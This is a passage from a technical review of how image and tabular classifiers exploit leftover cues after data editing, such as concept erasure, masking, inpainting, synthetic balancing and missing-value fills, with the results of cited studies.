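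They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment after normalising the images, which means rescaling each pixel to a mean of zero and a variance of one before the erasure. The description lengths were as follows:

| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Direct adjustment | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
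| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

ConvNeXt's description length fell from 5.09 on unedited images to 1.67 under QLEACE, by far the largest improvement. Swin's got worse, even though QLEACE had also backfired on Swin in the main experiment. Both results can hold because description length depends on the whole learning process. A network whose loss stays high for a long time and then suddenly drops can finish with a low loss and still have a high description length.

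In their conclusion, Quirke and Belrose write that they saw backfiring in all their quadratic methods and advise caution with them, but their own results do not support this. They report no backfiring with direct adjustment, and they correctly explain earlier in the paper that ALF-QLEACE cannot inject label information because it treats every image alike.

ALF-QLEACE gave ConvNeXt a slightly better score than the unedited images (4.92 against 5.09). Quirke and Belrose suspect that deleting the directions in which variance differs greatly between classes makes the remaining content easier to learn, much as data augmentation does, but their test was inconclusive. The evidence of leakage is much stronger for QLEACE because the improvement was large, its maps depend on the class, and there is a plausible account of what the network detected.

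The evidence is still indirect because ALF-QLEACE differs from QLEACE in how much it erases as well as in its use of labels, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the labels. A cleaner control would apply the same ten QLEACE maps to images chosen at random. The images would be just as distorted, but the distortion would not reveal the class. If the sudden drop in loss disappeared, the link between map and class must have caused the drop.

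The improvement would also be useless in practice, because choosing the right QLEACE map for a new photograph requires already knowing its class. Without that knowledge, a network that relied on the boxes would have no usable cue.

### Faint patterns that match the class

QLEACE visibly degrades the images, but research on availability attacks suggests that a fainter trace would do no less harm. In these attacks, an image owner adds a faint pattern to each image before publishing it, so that a classifier trained on the images without permission fails on ordinary ones.

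In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) investigated why availability attacks work. They took the patterns produced by several published attacks on CIFAR-10, gave each pattern the label of its image, and fitted a linear classifier to the patterns alone. It fitted 91.5% of the patterns from one attack and 100% of those from the others. A linear classifier fitted only 49.9% of the clean images. The attacks used different optimisation procedures, but all produced patterns that were much easier to classify than the images.

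To test whether such patterns are enough on their own, the team generated some without any optimisation. For each class, they drew random points around a different corner of a high-dimensional cube, turned each point into a pattern of square blocks, and added it faintly to an image of that class. The typical change was about 6 brightness levels out of 255. A ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, classified 13.5% of clean test images correctly after training on these images, compared with 94.7% after training on clean ones. Guessing would give 10%. The network learned almost nothing about the objects themselves, although they were still recognisable in the training images.

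The network picked up these patterns right away, and its test accuracy stayed low throughout training, whereas the ConvNeXt and Swin networks needed about 16 epochs to exploit the cues left by QLEACE. This difference makes sense if networks learn simple statistics first. A linear classifier can use the added patterns, while QLEACE is designed to leave nothing that a linear or quadratic classifier can use. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) builds on the same observation by using only linear classifiers to create the patterns.

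Yu and colleagues found that random cropping and flipping during training removed the effect of patterns made of independent pixels, but not of patterns made of 8-by-8 blocks. Ordinary data augmentation may therefore destroy fine-grained traces of an edit but leave coarse ones intact.

When 90% of the images in a mixed training set carried a pattern, the network still classified 85.7% of clean test images correctly, slightly more than the 82.6% it achieved when trained on the clean 10% alone. It evidently learned the content from the clean images. But when every image of one class carried a pattern and the other nine classes were clean, accuracy on that class fell to 2.7%, while accuracy on the others stayed at 94.7%. Editing every example of one class is therefore particularly risky, even if most of the dataset is untouched.

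These patterns were designed to be learned, so the experiments show what networks can pick up, but not how often a removal procedure leaves similar patterns by accident. An editor can also be trained to avoid leaving useful traces. In *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) trained one network to tell which way up a picture was, so that it would learn about objects without human labels. They planted a small arrow in each picture that revealed the answer. A second network, the "lens", made small changes to the pictures to make the task harder.

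To see what the first network had learned, the team trained a simple classifier to recognise objects from the network's internal features. Its accuracy was 17.8% without the lens and 76.8% with it, compared with 81.8% when there were no arrows. The lens was trained against a network that saw the edited pictures, so it would have been penalised for leaving any trace that gave away the answer. This may be why the edits did not replace one shortcut with another.

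### Substitute cues without an edit trace

A retrained model can also rely on a different shortcut when the edit leaves no trace. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show this in a linear model that predicts a number from several features. They assume that when several sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, training finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

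In one example, a genuine feature and two spurious ones all equal 1 in the only training example, and the target is 2. The smallest weights that fit are 2/3 for each feature. Deleting one spurious feature raises them to 1 for each of the two remaining features. The model now depends more on the remaining spurious feature, although the deletion removed the same column from every example and so could not have left a cue in any of them.

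They found a small effect of this kind in photographs of celebrities. A network had to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick, with hair colour and earrings as additional inputs. Without the hair-colour input, accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. Their table labels the remaining input as a necklace, but the figures match those they report elsewhere for earrings.

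Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found the same problem in image classifiers on a larger scale. Methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others. They built UrbanCars, a dataset for classifying cars by type, in which the type is correlated with both the background and another object in the picture. Each class has 4,000 training images, so only the shortcuts are unbalanced.

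In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) tested Just Train Twice on UrbanCars. The method closed the accuracy gap caused by misleading backgrounds but widened the one caused by misleading objects to 16.4 points. It gives some training examples more weight but edits none of them, so traces of editing cannot explain the wider gap.

Alavi also ran an experiment with edited photographs of birds, in which the background matched the type of bird 95% of the time and a watermark matched it 90% of the time. Giving every training picture a random background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark instead lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. The random backgrounds and watermarks were independent of the type of bird, so they could not become new shortcuts. Accuracy on the worst-affected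 group still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with random backgrounds and to 98.2% with both randomised.

Such losses do not necessarily mean that the model gives the other shortcut more weight. In Alavi's theoretical model, each cue has a fixed number of votes. Suppose the bird's shape has 2 votes, the background 4 and the watermark 3, and only the watermark is misleading. The correct answer then wins by 6 votes to 3. If training on random backgrounds removes the background's votes, the correct answer loses by 3 votes to 2, even though the watermark has the same influence as before. In Khani and Liang's example, by contrast, the weight of the remaining shortcut does increase.

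### Telling an edit trace from a substitute cue

Accuracy on edited test images cannot show whether the network relies on a substitute cue or a trace of the edit. Testing on unedited images is more informative, since they still contain the substitute cue but not the edit trace. But accuracy could also drop because unedited images differ from those used in retraining.

The most direct test is to swap the edits between classes. With QLEACE, a researcher would apply the dog map to a picture of a cat. If the network then classifies the picture as a dog, it is using the edit trace. If it still classifies the picture as a cat, it is using something in the picture itself, which could be the cat or a substitute cue. To test for a particular substitute, the researcher would keep the edit the same and change that cue, for example by replacing the background.

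A changed prediction means little without a suitable comparison, because any large edit can disturb a network. Alavi's automated search for shortcuts compared each edit's effect on the network's output with the effect of minor pixel changes, and it wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as swapping one background for another of the same type. When Alavi compared each edit with placebo edits of the same kind instead, the search produced no false confirmations. For QLEACE, the corresponding comparison is between a cat picture edited with the cat map and the same picture edited with the dog map, since both are distorted.

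These tests show what a network currently uses, but a shortcut that no longer affects predictions may still be available inside it. In *Association Restoration Test*, Lu and Ji (2026) examined networks after various treatments meant to make them stop using a shortcut. Several of these treatments were adapted from machine unlearning, which tries to remove something a trained model has learned. Lu and Ji located the shortcut in each network's internal features, amplified it, and passed the result to the network's original final layer.

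One dataset contained small dogs, mostly photographed indoors, and big dogs, mostly photographed outdoors. After one unlearning treatment, accuracy on the worst group (such as small dogs outdoors) was 70.6%, but amplifying the shortcut lowered it to 34.4%. A network retrained on balanced data lost only 2.2 points under the same amplification. Amplifying random directions had almost no effect, so general disruption does not explain the result.

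Lu and Ji used each picture's true label to choose which direction to amplify, but the effect persisted, though weaker, when they used the network's own prediction instead. A network that passes their test may still retain the shortcut, because they amplified only linear directions in the last layer of features, and a more complex intervention might bring it back.

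## Image datasets: outlines, blanked regions and inpainting marks

QLEACE altered every pixel of an image, but people editing photographs usually remove one object, such as a person, an animal or a mole. Several teams have removed such objects, trained a new classifier on the rest of the image, and found that it could still predict the label. The classifier may have learned from the background or from the size, position or outline of the hole. Better inpainting would remove the cues left by the hole but not those in the background.

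### Silhouettes and boxes

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested how much image classifiers rely on backgrounds. They sorted photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 5,045 training images and 450 test images in each. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. They then removed the object by blacking out its silhouette, covering it with a black box, or covering it with a box filled with copies of a strip of the background ("tiled box" below).

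They trained a ResNet-50, a deeper version of ResNet-18, on each version of the dataset and tested every network on every version. For comparison, they also trained networks on the unedited photographs, on objects cut out and placed on black, and on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly.

| Training images | Tested on silhouettes | Tested on black boxes | Tested on tiled boxes | Tested on unedited images |
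|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black silhouette | 70.9 | 36.8 | 42.5 | 48.9 |
| Black box | 37.9 | 54.3 | 42.5 | 42.1 |
| Tiled box | 40.8 | 38.5 | 50.3 | 49.1 |
| Unedited | 42.2 | 32.9 | 40.5 | 86.0 |
| Object on black | 27.9 | 23.6 | 22.6 | 54.6 |
| Object on random background | 26.7 | 15.3 | 14.6 | 73.2 |

The first three networks scored 42% to 49% on unedited photographs, and most of that accuracy must come from real background cues. Unedited photographs have no holes whose shape the networks could use, and the networks had seen hardly any objects in training.

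Much of the rest seems to come from the holes. The silhouette network scored 22 points lower on unedited images than on test images edited like its training images. The black-box network scored 12 points lower, and the tiled-box network only 1. The silhouette network probably relied on outlines, and the black-box network on the size and position of the box. Some of the loss could instead have come from the sudden absence of a large black area, but not from the unfamiliar objects, which were just as new to the tiled-box network.

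A silhouette also covers less of the background than a box does, which could account for part of the silhouette network's advantage. The network in the last row of the table was trained on random backgrounds, which were little help in predicting the class, yet it classified 26.7% of the silhouettes correctly and only 15.3% of the black boxes. Most of that difference presumably comes from the outline.

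Xiao and colleagues estimated how much the boxes alone help a network classify the images. The network trained on objects on black scored about 23% on the two boxed versions, and they attribute its above-chance accuracy to the size of the box. But the network did almost as well with tiled boxes as with black ones, although black boxes are much easier to see. It could also have learned from scraps of background left around the cut-out objects, because the team checked the cut-outs by hand only in the test set. The 15% scored by the random-background network is therefore a better estimate of how much boxes help a network that has never trained on them. A network that has trained on them can learn more from the boxes, as the black-box network apparently did.

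### Training on the mask alone

The most direct way to find out what a blanked region reveals is to train a classifier on that region alone. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) did this with photographs of people in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*. They trained ResNet-50 networks to predict whether a person was labelled male or female, where the labels reflected how annotators or caption writers had perceived the person. They oppose using such classifiers in practice and built these only to find out which parts of an image are associated with the label. They tested each network on the same kind of image it was trained on. The AUCs below are for COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes.

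| What the network could see | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 0.934 |
| The person on a black background | 0.927 |
| The background, with the person's silhouette blacked out | 0.796 |
| The background, with a black box over the person | 0.708 |
| A white silhouette on black | 0.748 |
| A white box on black | 0.580 |

A network given only the silhouette scored almost as well as one given the silhouette with its background, so the outline may account for most of the 0.796. The outline can show hair length and clothing as well as pose. A box hides all of these but still shows how much of the picture the person takes up. In the training images, people labelled female filled 18% of the picture on average and people labelled male 13%. Position mattered much less: a network given only the centre of the box scored 0.515.

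These scores cannot simply be subtracted to find the contribution of the background, because the background and the mask may reveal the same thing. A tennis court, for instance, suggests both a distant player and a small box. Still, a box with its background scored so much higher than a bare box that the background must contribute a good deal in COCO. In OpenImages, another public collection, the corresponding scores were 0.631 and 0.622, so the background added almost nothing to the box. (A second set of results gives 0.597 for the bare box.)

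Meister and colleagues also have evidence about the background that no mask could have affected. A simple classifier given only a list of which of COCO's 80 kinds of object appeared in each photograph had an AUC of 0.754. It associated hair driers, handbags and teddy bears with "female", and skateboards, ties and snowboards with "male". A box over the person would partly hide some of these objects, because people wear or carry them. However, even the average colour of the whole photograph, just three numbers, gave an AUC of 0.580, perhaps because many of the men were on grassy sports fields.

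The team concludes that trying to remove gender from such datasets is largely futile. They also trained a published system that learns which pixels to erase to hide gender, and 76.8% of the pixels it erased were in the background, which a classifier may need to recognise objects. They recommend leaving the images alone and designing models that account for differences between groups. The object lists and average colours support their view that substitute cues are everywhere. The silhouette results are weaker support, since a less revealing mask would have removed part of that signal.

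The size of the box is also a useful cue beyond a single dataset. A network trained on white boxes from COCO scored 0.632 on white boxes from OpenImages, slightly better than the 0.607 of a network that was also given the backgrounds. An ordinary test on a second dataset may therefore not reveal that a model relies on the mask.

### Covering more and more of a lesion

The diagnosis of a mole from a photograph should depend on the mole itself. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) removed the mole from the images in stages. They used 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection, and 2,594 from the ISIC Archive, which gathers images from clinics in several countries. They trained networks on 70% of each dataset and tested them on the rest, over ten random splits. They also trained on ISIC and tested on the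 Atlas.

First they blacked out the lesion but left its silhouette. Then they covered the silhouette with a black box, which hid the irregular border that dermatologists look for. Finally they enlarged the box to at least 250 by 250 pixels, about 70% of the 299-by-299 image, to hide the lesion's size as well.

The AUC fell as the team removed more of each image, but it stayed well above 0.5 even with the largest boxes. Networks trained and tested on completely black images scored exactly 0.5, so the test procedure was not leaking the answer. The team stresses that networks with the largest boxes still beat the 0.67 dermatologists scored on a published benchmark, but that comparison is not very meaningful because the dermatologists judged different lesions. The Atlas, at least, contains many textbook cases, and a simple seven-point checklist scores 0.917 on it.

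The largest boxes did not completely hide a lesion's size and position. A lesion too big for the box got a bigger one, and every box was centred on its lesion, so when a lesion was off-centre, part of its box could fall outside the picture and leave more skin visible. The team did not train a network on the boxes alone, as Meister and colleagues did, but another of their experiments partly makes up for this. They gave networks a grey map of each ISIC lesion that showed its outline and the location of five features dermatologists use, but no skin. These networks did worse than those that saw only the skin around a silhouette or an ordinary box.

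The maps also show the outline, so they should have done at least as well if it were the main source of information. The surrounding skin therefore probably contains real cues to the diagnosis. Bissoto and colleagues suspect marks of how the photographs were taken, such as dark corners, ink, gel bubbles and rulers, but did not test which ones mattered. The maps might also have done worse because they are harder to learn from for a network first trained on ordinary photographs.

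### The same edit on every image

A classifier cannot use a blanked region to tell classes apart if the region is identical in every image. *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) used this kind of blanking to check early COVID-19 classifiers. Many teams had taken their COVID-19 images from one public repository and their other images from elsewhere. One popular source of healthy lungs contained only X-rays of children. A network could therefore appear to diagnose COVID-19 by recognising which collection an image came from.

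Maguolo and Nanni put a black square over the centre of every X-ray, hiding most of the lungs, and trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to identify which of four collections each image came from. With the largest square, the AUC was at least 0.928 for every pair of collections and above 0.98 for all but one pair.

AlexNet needs square images, so the researchers resized each X-ray after adding the black square. In an elongated X-ray, this would have squashed the square into a rectangle whose shape revealed the original proportions. The researchers recognised that proportions could reveal the source, and in another run they cropped the X-rays to nearly the same proportions, evened out the contrast and used a smaller square. The network then identified only 59 of the 144 images from the COVID-19 repository, compared with 88 before. The lowest AUC was still 0.921, so proportions and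 contrast were not the only cues.

The cues must have been in the original X-rays, outside the part that the square covered. The published classifiers could have used them, but this does not prove that they did. Maguolo and Nanni therefore recommend that anyone reporting a result for the disease also report how well the network can recognise an image's source. They also mention a team that avoided the problem by collecting all its own images. That team reported an AUC of 0.80, while teams that mixed collections had reported accuracies of 92% to 98%.

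Arias-Londoño, Gómez-García and Moro-Velázquez (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images for the automatic detection*, used software to locate the lungs before a network classified each X-ray as COVID-19, other pneumonia or healthy. The collection held more than 79,500 X-rays. With this step the network was right 91.5% of the time, the lowest score among their three ways of preparing the images, though they considered it the most explainable. If cues outside the lungs had been helping, a lower score would be expected. But restricting a network to the lungs does not remove every cue to an image's source, since the size and shape of the lungs can still distinguish children from adults.

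When the object varies in size and position, using the same hole in every image would mean covering most of the picture. The alternative is to compare two sets of images edited in the same way. To test existing networks, Xiao and colleagues pasted cut-out objects onto backgrounds taken either from other images of the same class or from images of random classes. Both sets had the same rough edges, so they differed only in the class of the background.

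| ResNet-50 trained on | Unedited images | Background of the same class | Background of a random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% |
| The nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% |

The network trained on the full ImageNet lost 13.9 points from cutting and pasting alone and only 6.0 from the wrong class of background. The other network lost 6.4 and 14.3 points, respectively. Each lost about 20 points in total, so without the middle column both would seem to depend on the background to about the same extent.

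Changing the fill is an easier check. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on black, white and random-noise backgrounds. If a result is the same on all three, the colour of the fill did not cause it, but the outline still could have, because it is equally visible on each background.

### What inpainting can leave behind

Inpainting software fills a hole with content that suits the rest of the picture. A good result has no blank area or outline, so inpainting is an attractive way to remove objects. But objects also affect parts of the picture that they do not cover. If an editor paints out a dog but leaves its shadow, the shadow is remaining signal that a retrained classifier can still learn from, however convincing the new grass is. *GeoRemover* (2025) was designed to remove an object's shadow and reflection as well as the object. *OSOR* (2026) points out that general inpainting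 systems depend on an accurate mask when an object's effects extend beyond the object itself. A larger mask would cover the shadow but also remove more of the background.

The fill-in can also reflect the shape of the mask. *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (2025) describes how inpainting networks can learn to follow the mask's boundary instead of the scene. To correct this fault, it varies the mask during training and requires consistent results. These papers aim to improve image quality, so they do not show that a classifier would exploit the faults. But a fill-in that follows the mask could let a classifier recover an outline that a person would not notice.

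Xiao and colleagues avoided inpainting because it could put back what the editor had removed. For example, if the editor had cut an insect out of a picture of a flower, the inpainting network might have learned to fill such a gap with an insect.

### Synthetic images that balance the groups

Instead of removing a misleading background, one can add generated images whose background does not match the class, but this can create a new cue. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) explain why in *From Fake to Real*, using the example of landbirds, which mostly appear on land, and waterbirds, which mostly appear on water.

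Suppose there are 100 real photographs of each kind of bird, 95 of them on the usual background. To balance the groups, someone generates 90 landbirds on water and 90 waterbirds on land:

| Background and source | Landbirds | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Land, real | 95 | 5 |
| Water, real | 5 | 95 |
| Land, synthetic | 0 | 90 |
| Water, synthetic | 90 | 0 |

There are now 95 birds of each kind on each background, so the background alone doesn't predict the kind of bird. But a network that can recognise synthetic images can use the background as before on real images and reverse the rule on synthetic ones. It would be right for 370 of the 380 images, or 97.4%, compared with 95% for the background alone before balancing.

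Qraitem and colleagues prove that no choice of added images can completely avoid this problem when different backgrounds dominate different classes. Adding images does not change the real ones, so the background still predicts the class among them. The theorem is about the data, however, and a network can exploit the pattern only if it can tell real images from synthetic ones. The paper cites evidence that image generators leave detectable fingerprints.

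Their remedy is to train the network in two stages, first on synthetic images alone, with equal numbers in every combination of class and background, and then on the real images. All the images within a stage come from the same source, so the network can't use the source to predict the class.

The team compared the two-stage method with two ways of mixing real and synthetic images, using pictures of faces and animals. Between 90% and 99.9% of the real training images in each class followed the misleading pattern. With ordinary training, the two-stage method always did at least as well as both alternatives on the worst-affected group. On one face dataset where 95% of the images followed the pattern, it did more than 10 points better. This suggests that whether an image was real or synthetic had been a harmful cue, but the order of training may also have helped in other ways. A more direct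 test would be to train a network with extra synthetic pictures of smiling women, then show it synthetic pictures of unsmiling women. If it called them "smiling" too, it would be using the images' synthetic origin as a cue.

In the second stage, the network can relearn the background shortcut because the real images are still unbalanced. Qraitem and colleagues therefore combine the method with others, such as giving more weight to the group with the worst results. Boland and colleagues instead use clean data to guide the network throughout training. They tune a "teacher" network on a small, hand-picked set of medical images without the shortcut. A "student" network then trains on the large, biased set, with a penalty for departing from the teacher's predictions, both at the output and at intermediate layers. This method needs no edited or synthetic images, but it does require finding enough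 clean ones.

### Generated edits as a test

Image generators can also help test a trained classifier. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) introduces FastDiME, which adds or removes a suspected shortcut, such as a pacemaker in a chest X-ray. The researcher then measures how much the classifier's prediction changes.

FastDiME uses a diffusion model, a generator that has learned to turn noise into images. It adds some noise to the X-ray and removes it step by step, while a separate classifier steers the result towards "no pacemaker". In the later steps it also compares the image with the original and restores the areas that have hardly changed, which keeps most of the edit near the pacemaker.

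To check that the method detects shortcuts, the team trained classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive examples had the suspected shortcut. At 50% the data were balanced, so the shortcut did not help predict the label. The table shows the average change in the predicted probability when FastDiME added or removed the shortcut.

| Shortcut and prediction | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
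| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Chest drain, collapsed lung | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Ruler, malignant lesion | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Smile, age | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The changes in the last column are probably mostly due to the disturbance that any edit causes. For pacemakers, chest drains and rulers, they went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. A change of 0.12 would therefore be poor evidence that a classifier relies on pacemakers, but 0.36 is good evidence. For rulers, this measure barely distinguishes the 75% classifier from the balanced one. The direction of the change is more informative, since adding a ruler raised the predicted probability of malignancy by an average of 0.09 for the 75% classifier and 0.03 for the balanced one.

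The generator can also be biased. If most patients with pacemakers in its training data had enlarged hearts, it might shrink the heart while removing the pacemaker. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by training the steering classifier only on patients with the disease, so it could not use signs of disease to detect pacemakers. They also suggest adding the edited images to a classifier's training data, which could bring back the problem that Qraitem and colleagues describe. If most of the edited X-rays came from sick patients, the generator's marks would be correlated with disease.

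Müller and colleagues already train classifiers on generated edits, using the system that painted over coloured dots. They also used it to paint over text and markers in the corners of chest X-rays showing healthy lungs, COVID-19 and pneumonia. Heatmaps of the classifier's attention then shifted from the corners towards the lungs. But they had no test images free of shortcuts, so they could not measure whether the new classifier was better at diagnosis.

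### A cross-test for the three explanations

A more complete test needs two networks, one trained on the edited images and one on the originals, and three sets of test images. For example, a hospital might want to detect enlarged hearts and use inpainting to remove pacemakers from its X-rays. The first test set has pacemakers painted out in the same way as the edited training images. The second contains the same X-rays before editing. The third contains only X-rays of patients who never had a pacemaker, some with enlarged hearts and some without.

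The retrained network should behave differently depending on what it has learned:

| What the retrained network mainly uses | Edited set | Unedited set | Patients who never had a pacemaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heart | High AUC | High AUC | High AUC |
| A substitute cue, such as the hospital | High AUC | High AUC | High only if the cue still goes with the disease |
| The marks of inpainting | High AUC | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |

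The third set, X-rays of patients without pacemakers, is the most useful for detecting reliance on inpainting marks. A low score on the unedited set could instead result from the visible pacemakers, since the network's training images contained none. The third set avoids this problem because the training data included many similar unedited X-rays.

Testing the network trained on the originals shows how well the editing worked. If it relied on pacemakers, it should do well on the unedited set and badly on the third set. Weng and colleagues found a large drop of this kind in their most biased pacemaker classifier, although their test set was a balanced mixture of patients with and without pacemakers. Its AUC fell from 0.98 on data with the same bias as its training set to 0.58 on the balanced mixture. If such a network still does well after the pacemakers are removed, the editing has probably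 left something behind that the retrained network could use too, such as the wires that lead to the heart.

The table cannot always show whether a classifier used the heart or a substitute cue. Telling them apart requires test images in which the substitute no longer correlates with the disease. Researchers usually look for these at another hospital, but hospitals differ in many ways at once. Maguolo and Nanni covered the lungs in X-rays and trained a network to separate COVID-19 images from the rest, each time leaving one of the non-COVID-19 collections out of training. When they left out the children's X-rays, the AUC was 0.36 or 0.42, depending on how they divided the COVID-19 images. The network had apparently learned to recognise the non-COVID-19 collections it had trained on and classified almost everything else as COVID-19. An AUC below 0.5 shows that something is wrong, but doesn't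 identify the cue responsible.

Xiao and colleagues' first table is a partial version of this test. It has edited and unedited images but no third set, because a photograph that never had a dog in it cannot belong to the class "dog". The full test therefore works only for things that can be absent without changing the label, such as pacemakers and rulers. Even for these, a moderately lower score on the third set does not necessarily indicate a shortcut, because patients without pacemakers may have milder disease that is harder to detect. A network trained only on patients who never had a pacemaker would show what score to expect on that set.

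## Tabular data: fill values, missing entries and proxies

Every row of a table has the same columns, so an editor can delete one column from all of them without leaving a trace in any row. This is a cleaner edit than removing an object from photographs, which leaves a different hole in each image because the object can be anywhere. Even if the editor used the labels to choose the column, its deletion is identical in positive and negative rows and cannot help a model tell them apart.

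A model retrained after such a uniform edit can only use the other columns. These often include proxies, which carry much of the same information as the deleted column. For example, a bank that deletes its customers' ages may still record when each customer first opened an account.

Editors also delete individual cells, perhaps because a value could identify a patient or because an attribution method ranks different features highest in different rows. The pattern of blanks then varies from row to row, and a classifier may be able to predict the label from it.

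### A worked example with two columns

Suppose a table has two columns, A and B, and 1,000 rows, half of them positive. An editor blanks one cell in each row. The blank cell is in column A in 90% of the positive rows and 20% of the negative rows, and in column B in the rest.

| | Positive rows | Negative rows |
|---|---|---|
| A blank | 450 | 100 |
| B blank | 50 | 400 |

The rule "A blank means positive" is right for 450 positive rows and 400 negative ones, or 85% of the table. It doesn't use the values in the columns, so it would be just as accurate if both columns had contained random numbers.

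This is hard to repair. If the editor deletes column A, B is still blank in 50 positive rows and 400 negative ones, so the rule "B blank means negative" is also right for 85% of rows. The editor could instead blank A in another 350 negative rows, so that A is blank equally often in both classes. But those rows would then have two blanks, which no positive row has, and the best rule would still be right for 85% of rows. To remove the cue, the editor has to make each combination of blanks equally common in both classes, not just match the number of blanks in each column.

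### How a model detects the blanks

Many learning algorithms need a value in every cell, so blanks must be filled, and how easily a model can detect them depends on the fill value. Some editors use a sentinel, a number such as −999 that never occurs naturally. A decision tree, which sorts rows by a series of yes/no tests on their columns, can separate these cells with a single test, such as whether column A is below −998.

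Another option is to fill missing entries with the column's mean. The mean is a plausible value, but using it for every blank produces a spike at one point in the column. A decision tree can isolate that spike with two splits, one on each side. A third option is to add an indicator column with a 1 wherever a value is missing, which gives the model the mask directly.

The choice of fill value matters more for simple models. Suppose A and B contain random numbers unrelated to the label. Filling the blanks with the column mean then leaves each column with the same average in both classes, and by the theorem behind LEACE, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the table. A tree or neural network can still use the fact that 90% of the A values in positive rows are now identical, compared with 20% in negative rows. If the fill value is −999, even a linear classifier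 can reach 85% accuracy by checking which of the two numbers is lower.

Some newer models accept missing values without a fill-in. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) describes a network that receives missing values as a "not a number" code. Its developers pretrained it on artificial tables, 21% to 27% of which had gaps, some concentrated in particular groups of rows. *Pattern-Aware Graph Neural Networks for Handling Missing Data* (2026) describes a network that receives a code for each row's pattern of gaps. Fixed random codes worked 98% as well as learned ones, which suggests that the codes help mainly by distinguishing the patterns.

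These designs are useful when missing values are informative. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) defines this as a pattern of gaps whose probability depends on the label, and notes that indicator columns can then reduce prediction error. The two-column example also fits this definition, but there the editor created the relationship between the gaps and the label. Lower error with indicator columns therefore doesn't show whether the gaps will be informative when the model is in use.

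### Fill values in hospital records

The clearest evidence that models learn from fill values comes from medical records. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, used explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate contribution from each column. Plotting a column's contribution as a curve shows how each value raises or lowers the predicted risk.

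One model predicted deaths from pneumonia. Heart rate was missing for 91% of the patients, and the dataset recorded it as zero. No recorded heart rates fell between 38 and 125, so a zero evidently meant that the heart rate was normal. The model gave these patients the lowest risk on the curve, −0.04 on a logarithmic scale. It filled the gap between 38 and 125 from the abnormal rates on either side, which added 0.22 to the risk. Recording a patient's normal heart rate instead of leaving it missing would therefore raise the predicted odds of death by about 30%. Previous users of the dataset had not noticed this problem.

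The model would still be accurate on the test set, where normal heart rates were also missing, and in any hospital that kept leaving them out.

Filling with the mean caused a different error in MIMIC-II, a set of intensive care records. The P/F ratio measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood, and values around 1,000 are healthy. Doctors often skip the measurement when a patient seems to be breathing well, so it was missing for 60% of patients. These patients were all assigned the measured average, 323.6. The model's risk curve dropped sharply at that value because most patients assigned to it had healthy lungs. Patients with a measured ratio of about 323 would also get a low predicted risk, although they were in danger. The error hardly affected overall accuracy because the prediction was right for the much larger group without a measurement.

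Chen and colleagues recommend a separate code such as −1 in this case. This makes the blanks easier to detect, so it is unsuitable for hiding a deletion. When values are genuinely missing, though, a separate code distinguishes unmeasured patients from measured ones.

They also built a detector for harmful mean fills. It looks for unusually sharp bends in the risk curves and checks whether any lie at a column's mean. It flagged 4 of the 13 continuous columns in MIMIC-II.

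More sophisticated ways of filling in missing values did not solve the problem. The team tried MissForest, which predicts each missing value from the other columns, and a method that averages the values of the most similar patients. Both filled in P/F ratios well below the healthy level, probably because they had to learn from patients whose doctors had been worried enough to measure the ratio. This made the predicted risk misleadingly low for patients with measured ratios anywhere from 0 to 800, a wider range than the mean fill had affected. Both methods also added many small spikes to the curve for urea.

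Even when the blanks in one column are hidden, a model may be able to infer from other columns which values were missing. Chen and colleagues trained models to use the rest of a patient's record, including whether the patient died, to predict whether a value was missing. The AUC was above 0.84 for seven of the nine columns with gaps and about 0.99 for sodium. The strongest clue for sodium was whether bilirubin was also missing. The blood panel that includes bilirubin always includes sodium, so a patient with a bilirubin result almost certainly had a sodium result.

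An editor could adapt an existing test for missing data to check an edited table. To run it, one gives the missing entries in a column a unique code, trains a model to predict the label, and tests whether the code's contribution differs from zero. In simulated data, the test was positive in 88.5% to 91% of cases when the gaps depended on other columns, and in 0.5% to 8% when they were random. For an edited table, a positive result would mean that the blanks help predict the label, but it would not show whether the editor had caused this or the blanks had been informative already.

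### When missing entries are a legitimate cue

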